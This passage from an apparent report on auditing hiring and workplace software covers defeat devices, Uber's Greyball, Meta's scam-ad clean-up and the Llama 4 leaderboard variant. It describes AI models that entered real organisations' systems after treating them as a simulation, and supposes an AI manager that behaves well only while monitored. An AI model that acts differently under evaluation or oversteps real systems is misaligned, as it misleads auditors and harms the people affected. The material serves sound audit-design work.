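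Since 2016, the EU has also required manufacturers to declare any way a car reduces or switches off its emissions controls outside the conditions of the on-road test. American rules already required them to list and justify such features. Before the scandal, the EU defined defeat devices in nearly the same words as the US but had no comparable procedure for declaring and reviewing them.

Muncrief and colleagues summarise testimony to the British parliament in which Volkswagen's representatives seemed to argue that EU law did not forbid a car from recognising a test. They also seemed to argue that the exhaust gas recirculation system was not part of the emissions controls, although it was the main way most of the cars at issue limited nitrogen oxides. If that were right, changing the system during a test would not count as using a defeat device. A rule for hiring software could fail in the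 same way if it covered changes to the model but not to the prompt or the cut-off score.

By October 2023, European authorities had found no evidence of a defeat device since 2020, according to the European Commission's *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023). This is encouraging because the authorities were by then testing cars on the road and looking for such devices, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of device that nobody has thought of. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* warned against screening only for known types, after small changes to test procedures had produced dramatic changes in emissions. Auditors of hiring tools can similarly change details that should not matter, such as file format or submission time, and check whether selection rates change.

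### Uber's Greyball

When Uber entered a city where its service was illegal or disputed, officials could look for violations by ordering rides through the app. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify these officials and avoid picking them up.

*Uber Uses Ubiquitous Surveillance to Identify and Block Regulators* (Schneier) quotes the New York Times, which broke the story in March 2017, on how Uber identified officials. Uber drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched for people who frequently opened and closed the app there. It also checked whether a user's credit card was linked to an institution such as a police credit union. Officials identified this way might see cars on the map that didn't exist (Fortune, 2017). Uber could also cancel their requests or show that no cars were available.

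An investigation by the City of Portland, Oregon, later found that when Uber started operating there in December 2014, it used Greyball to block 17 accounts and deny 29 ride requests by enforcement officers (Fortune, 2017). Sixteen of the 17 accounts belonged to government officials, so Uber rarely misidentified the people it flagged. The figures do not show how many officials it missed.

The press exposed the practice more than two years after Uber began blocking Portland's officers. According to the Times, the tool troubled some of the people at Uber who knew about it. An officer who sees no available cars has little reason to suspect deception, since ordinary customers sometimes see none either. The officers could have tested for it by asking a resident with no connection to the city government to open the app at the same place and time. If the resident repeatedly saw cars when the officer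 did not, the officer's account would be the likely reason.

Uber said in March 2017 that it would no longer use Greyball against officials. The City of Portland's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) notes that the city's pilot scheme for ride-hailing companies had already prohibited them from blocking city officials. Permanent rules, in force from January 2016, also required companies and drivers to submit to compliance audits.

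A hiring vendor could recognise an auditor's account in the same way. The auditor could guard against this by using an account that the vendor cannot trace to them, since more realistic test applications would not disguise the account.

### Meta's clean-up of its advertising library

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching it for scams, many of which featured fake celebrity endorsements. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted a Reuters investigation, based on internal company documents, that described Meta's response.

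Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to the documents, was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the final week, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not impose the requirement.

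Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did protect some people, whereas Volkswagen's test mode reduced emissions only during the test.

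But the search results could exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and 1,000 of them match the regulators' searches. If Meta deletes 950 of those and no others, regulators see a 95% decline, while the true decline is 9.5%. The regulators would get a better estimate from a random sample of the advertisements that users saw, or from search terms that Meta could not anticipate. Godinot and colleagues also use the case in their argument for audits with hidden queries.

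Meta extended the method to other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate regulators' searches. It also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, which left out those it had already blocked. Meta's systems also began rechecking advertisements whenever they appeared in a new search, so an outsider's search could improve the results the outsider was trying to measure.

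Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. In its own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in markets that required it. However, Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked advertisements more often in other countries. A regulator that looked only at its own market would have overestimated the overall benefit.

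Meta did not need software that recognises an inspection, and neither does a vendor that balances its screener only for the groups in a bias audit. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook's algorithm also changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, but the timing alone does not establish that the change was a response to the study.

### The Llama 4 variant on a public leaderboard

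In April 2025 Meta submitted a language model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The model briefly ranked second. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model, so the ranking did not apply to it.

Ferrara treats this as the clearest case of a defeat device triggered by metadata, because questions from the leaderboard went to the experimental version. It may be simpler to say that Meta submitted one product and released another. Neither model had to recognise that it was being evaluated, and the word "Experimental" was a hint to readers that the versions differed. It is debatable whether that hint disclosed enough for the case to fail Ferrara's condition that the switch be concealed.

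LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy within days, saying that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and announced changes to its rules. The problem surfaced sooner than Volkswagen's, partly because the public could use the released model. Applicants and regulators rarely have such access to a hiring tool. An audit report could reduce the risk of a similar discrepancy by giving the exact model version, prompt and settings, so that the employer could check whether they match its own.

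### Inspections of workplaces

Labour inspections of factories raise the same problem, even without software. A manager who knows the date of a visit can correct the timesheets, unlock the fire exits and coach workers on what to tell the inspector. Comparing announced and unannounced visits could measure the effect if inspectors choose at random which factories get notice. Suppose they give notice to 100 factories and visit another 100 without warning. If they find unpaid overtime at 30 of the first group and 45 of the second, notice kept inspectors from finding it in about 15 of every 100 inspections.

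The comparison alone would not show whether the managers hid the overtime or stopped it. Inspectors would have to return unannounced to find out. This distinction matters more for software because a vendor can restore an old prompt or cut-off score in seconds, while a factory needs time and money to change its working conditions back.

None of the cases above involves a hiring tool, or a system for managing workers that behaved differently for a labour inspector. Greyball comes closest, since Uber also uses software to assign rides to drivers, but the officers it blocked were enforcing transport rules, not checking how Uber treated its drivers. The lack of employment cases is only weak evidence that such conduct is rare there. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years until researchers measured emissions on the road, and journalists made the Greyball and Meta cases public. Employers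 and vendors control most of the records that would reveal similar conduct in hiring.

Workplace algorithms have rarely been inspected, and employers with poor results have easier options than building software that behaves differently under inspection. The absence of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if regulators began to test these tools regularly.

Data-protection authorities can inspect delivery platforms, whose software assigns orders to couriers and may rate or suspend them. A company that demonstrates the software on a prepared account can choose settings that look fair. Misleading an inspector is harder if the inspector collects records of past orders and compares them with the couriers' own phone records, because the company would have had to treat couriers differently at the time or falsify its data to match records it doesn't control.

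### Real systems mistaken for tests

A system can also mistake real conditions for a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

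Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody had arranged for the models to behave differently under inspection. Their instructions described a simulation, which gave them a reason to treat the situation as one, but they gave too little weight to evidence that it was real. Volkswagen's software also treated many real drives as tests, but that mistake reduced the cars' emissions. The harm from mistaking real use for a test therefore depends on how the system behaves when it treats its situation as a test.

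A hiring agent could mistake real applicants for simulated ones, or the reverse. Suppose a vendor tells it that all the applicants are simulated, then accidentally connects it to a real mailbox. If the agent ignores signs that the applicants are real, it might reject people carelessly or send them messages meant for a trial. If it takes an auditor's invented applicants for real ones, the auditor sees its ordinary behaviour and the audit is more accurate. An employer can guard against the first mistake by preventing a test system from contacting real applicants, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of whether they are real.

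## Evidence from live decisions instead of tests

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen measured cars' emissions on the road. Auditors can similarly study workplace software's decisions about real jobs and workers, where a model may have no test to detect. But they have less control over who applies, how the software is set up and what gets recorded.

### Fictitious applicants in real hiring channels

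A correspondence study can observe ordinary hiring because the employer doesn't know that some of the applicants are invented. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each of 108 companies, with each company's vacancies in different counties. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the researchers sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs.

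Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. That is an impact ratio of 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But companies differed widely, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method under which about one in 20 such identifications should be wrong.

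Even this experiment was barely large enough to judge individual companies. With 500 applications from each group and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of a company's gap is roughly

√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 500) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

Matching applications within each job reduces this somewhat, but a company with the average gap of about two points would still be hard to distinguish from one with no gap.

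Whether an applicant is contacted also depends on both software and recruiters, so a gap in contact rates doesn't show which caused it. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain the differences between employers. Their experiment ended before ChatGPT appeared.

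A new study that sent fictitious applications to employers would encounter AI screening more often than earlier studies did. According to surveys cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have sent such applications to employers known to screen with AI, though one may exist. Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline and colleagues but sent the applications directly to AI models instead of employers.

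Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, report on 36,880 applications that they sent in 2016 and 2017, so the data are much older than the publication date suggests. Black men faced a callback gap of 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office support. An auditor who tested a screener only on clerical vacancies could therefore miss a larger gap elsewhere.

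### Whether a model could spot the invented applicants

To avoid making employers suspicious, Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications, never used the same name, email address or phone number twice at one company, and varied the layout of the résumés. Each résumé listed a school near the job and past work for nearby employers. The contact rate was nearly three times that of a well-known 2004 study, which suggests that recruiters found the applicants plausible.

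Nobody has shown that a language model would recognize an audit's fictitious job applications as fake. A screener that reads one application at a time would have little evidence to judge by. A system that can search all 1,000 applications to one company might find that they reuse the same phrases and layouts, and an agent with web access could notice that none of the applicants appears online.

Researchers sometimes leave more obvious clues. The fictitious résumés in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of commercial AI systems, initially shared one phone number and one email pattern. The paper recommends that future audits use web domains and phone numbers reserved for examples, so that no real person's details appear by accident. But a model that recognizes them could tell that the applicant is fictitious. Field studies can't use reserved contact details because they measure whether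 employers call or write back.

Using AI to write the test résumés creates another problem, because the screener may favor some models' writing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found such a preference, and it was unrelated to the candidates' quality. A pair of applications written by the same model can still be compared with each other, but their selection rate may not reflect how the screener treats real people.

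Recognition might show up in the overall contact rate. Suppose a screener recognises half of the invented applicants in an experiment like that of Kline and colleagues. If it rejects all the applicants it recognises, the contact rates fall to about 12.6% and 11.5%, and the researchers would probably notice. If it instead treats those applicants equally well, the rates become 25.1% and 24.1%, which halves the gap without making the result look odd.

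Some hiring websites block invented applicants. Kline and colleagues had to drop several companies from later rounds of their study because of new technical barriers. Identity checks would make such studies even harder.

### Records collected by workers

Ride-hailing drivers can't run experiments on the software that sets their pay, but they can compare the records it creates during ordinary paid work. These records don't come from tests, so they don't depend on whether the software can detect one.

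*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. Data-protection law entitles people to the data that companies hold about them, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange requested the drivers' data on their behalf. The study focused mainly on dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in 2023 and which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

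Before the change, Uber kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. Afterward, it removed fares from drivers' weekly reports, barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid, and didn't disclose all the factors that determined pay. Since about the end of 2024, it has told drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each fare.

Uber said its average share had stayed stable, and the records support this, as the mean was still 25%. But the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, which an average across trips does not show. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%.

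Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Under Uber's definition, which excludes waiting time, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, since passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. The drivers volunteered for the study from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been more likely to take part.

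One result from the study by Binns and colleagues looks doubtful. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from its distance, timing and other features, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, which they interpret as a sign that drivers' experience had stopped being useful. But a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, so the low score may reflect something other than unpredictable pay, perhaps a change in the data. The researchers found that the field for the original fare had a different meaning between February 2022 and February 2023.

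The researchers discovered this by checking the field with individual drivers. Uber's files also lacked trip identifiers, so they had to match payments to trips by time. A company can make the records it supplies hard to use without falsifying them.

In Colorado, a drivers' union worked with researchers on a tool that estimates the platform's share of each fare. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said the data helped them pass a state disclosure law. According to *FareShare* (2025), the law requires transparency about both drivers' pay and riders' prices, and Colorado has enforced it since February 2025.

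Calacci and colleagues also describe a study by Rideshare Drivers United, a group of California drivers that campaigns for better pay. The group calculated earnings of $6.20 an hour after expenses from 12,000 rides by 55 drivers, far less than drivers had been promised during the campaign for a 2020 ballot measure. The figure depends on which expenses and working hours the group counted. A company that disputes it could publish its own data.

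### How pooled reports can go wrong

Anyone who pools records has to trust the people who contribute them. Suppose 21 employers combine their figures on the invented résumé screener, each with 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Twenty honestly report that it selected 50 white and 35 Black applicants. The last employer wants the tool to pass and falsely reports that it selected no white applicants and all 100 Black applicants. The pooled figures then show that the tool selected 1,000 of 2,100 white applicants and 800 of 2,100 Black applicants, so the one false report raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80.

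Ignoring unusual reports would stop this one, but it would also exclude honest employers with unusual applicants. The decentralised method of Biswas and colleagues instead checks each contributor's reports against its own earlier ones, without a central organisation to collect the counts. It weights each new report as follows:

1. It uses the contributor's earlier reports to predict how many cases will come from each group and how many in each group will receive a positive decision.
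2. It measures how far the new counts are from these predictions, in standard deviations, and takes the largest difference, *S*, up to a maximum of 8.
3. It multiplies the new counts by 1 ÷ (1 + *S*)² before adding them to the total.

Suppose an employer has so far selected 40% of one group and now reports on 150 more applicants. The predicted number of selections is 60, with a standard deviation of 6. If the other counts match their predictions, a report of 66 selections gives *S* = 1 and a weight of 1/4. A report of 150 gives the maximum *S* and a weight of 1/81.

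Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest contributors and between one and 19 dishonest ones, who adjusted their figures in each round to make an unfair model look fair. On a set of biographies, the attack succeeded in 97% of runs when the researchers added up the counts, 24% when they used medians and 3% when they used the new method.

A simpler liar, who submits the same false figures every time, might do better. Their reports never depart from the prediction, so this formula gives them nearly full weight. Honest reports vary by chance and would typically get about a fifth of full weight. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade defences based on past reports, but argue that these attackers can no longer adapt to everyone else's figures. A check for reports that vary too little might catch such attackers.

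The method also assumes that the software stays the same during the audit. If drivers had used it while Uber was introducing dynamic pricing, their honest reports would suddenly have differed from their earlier ones, and the method would have given less weight to the change they wanted to measure. The method suits an audit of a fixed model better than long-term monitoring of pay.

### Comparing an audit with later decisions

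An employer that has both an audit result and a log of later decisions can compare the two. Suppose a screener selected 44% of Black applicants during the audit and 36% in ordinary use. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions required in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

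Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. With 0.44 and 0.36, this gives

7.851 × (0.2464 + 0.2304) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 585

The employer therefore needs about 585 decisions on Black applicants from the audit and another 585 from ordinary use. Detecting a fall of two percentage points, from 44% to 42%, would take about 9,600 of each. The employer may also want to know whether the fall affected only one group. If the rate for white applicants stays at 44%, the employer needs about 1,190 decisions per group from the audit and the same number from ordinary use to show that the gap between the groups has changed.

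Few vacancies attract many applicants from a minority group. Positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, but only 3.6% of applicants said they were Black, or about 86 per position. An employer could combine positions to get a larger sample, but this could hide differences between them. Across all the positions, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

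The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to remove bias from every model it produced. Researchers it funded had inspected seven of the models and found that their training included constraints against adverse impact. These classifiers couldn't recognise a test, so the disparities in use must have had another cause. Perhaps the applicants for some positions differed from the people in the data pymetrics had used to check its models.

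A difference in applicants could also produce the whole fall from 44% to 36%. Suppose the screener always selects 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones. If 60% of the audit's applicants are experienced, it selects

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

If only 40% of the later applicants are experienced, it selects

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

The screener has applied the same rule to every applicant. More data would only make the employer more certain of a difference unrelated to the audit.

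Resubmitting logged applications through the audit set-up would distinguish between the two explanations, as it would for an EU provider. A rate of 44% would suggest that the set-up caused the difference, while 36% would suggest that the applicants did. The employer should first rerun the applications through the ordinary channel, with the original model version, prompt and settings, to measure how much decisions change because of randomness or dates that are now old. If the set-up is responsible, the employer can change one feature of it at a time to find the cause.

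This design also needs fewer applications, because each one is compared with itself. Suppose the audit set-up changes 9% of applications from rejected to selected and 1% from selected to rejected, a net rise of eight points in the selection rate. About 120 applications would then give the same 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Bommasani and colleagues have shown that resubmission is possible on a large scale. They had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models. The company could produce results for only 939 of the applicants because its infrastructure had changed over the years. Resubmission is impossible if a vendor has deleted the old versions of its models. It is also harder for an agent that assigns shifts, since each decision depends on who was available and what the agent had decided earlier.

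An employer could instead mark a random half of its incoming applications as part of an audit. Randomisation would make the two halves similar on average, so a difference in selection rates would suggest that the mark affected decisions. Employers can run field experiments on real applicants. *Better Together* (2025) reports two, in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé screening. But if marking an application improves someone's chances, the employer would have trouble justifying the experiment to the unmarked applicants.

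### What live records leave out

Outsiders rarely get the records they need. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data and had no right to veto their findings, but the researchers worry that those findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. The review found that access to information strongly affected how people designed such audits. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one.

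Privacy limits what even people with access to the data can learn. About 60% of pymetrics' applicants had no race on record. Employers could ask applicants for more personal data, but applicants may reasonably fear how employers will use it. The problem is worse in small workplaces, where a table of promotions by race and sex might identify individuals. Small workplaces also accumulate decisions slowly. A firm that considers 20 women for promotion each year would need about 29 years to reach 585 decisions.

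Research on live decisions can take so long that the software has changed by the time the results appear. Kline and colleagues sent the last applications in their experiment three years before Michigan Public (2024) reported on a follow-up paper. Braun and colleagues published their paper in 2026, about nine years after sending their last applications. An employer that monitors its own logs can get results much faster.

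Logs of live decisions leave out some harms, such as when a job seeker doesn't see an advertisement because an algorithm showed it to other people. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research and 16 interviews. In it, Amazon warehouse workers described differences between the work they did and the work the tracking system recorded, which a person sometimes had to step in to resolve. An auditor who relied on the system's records could conclude that it treated equally productive workers equally, even if it had failed to count some of their work.

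An adaptive manager might also infer that someone could later examine any of its decisions, and so behave well all the time. A comparison between audits and ordinary use would then correctly find no difference, and this consistent good behaviour is partly the aim of monitoring. But it might last only as long as the monitoring. If the employer stopped keeping logs, or let the manager make some decisions in unrecorded phone calls, its past decisions would be a poor guide to how it treated people from then on.
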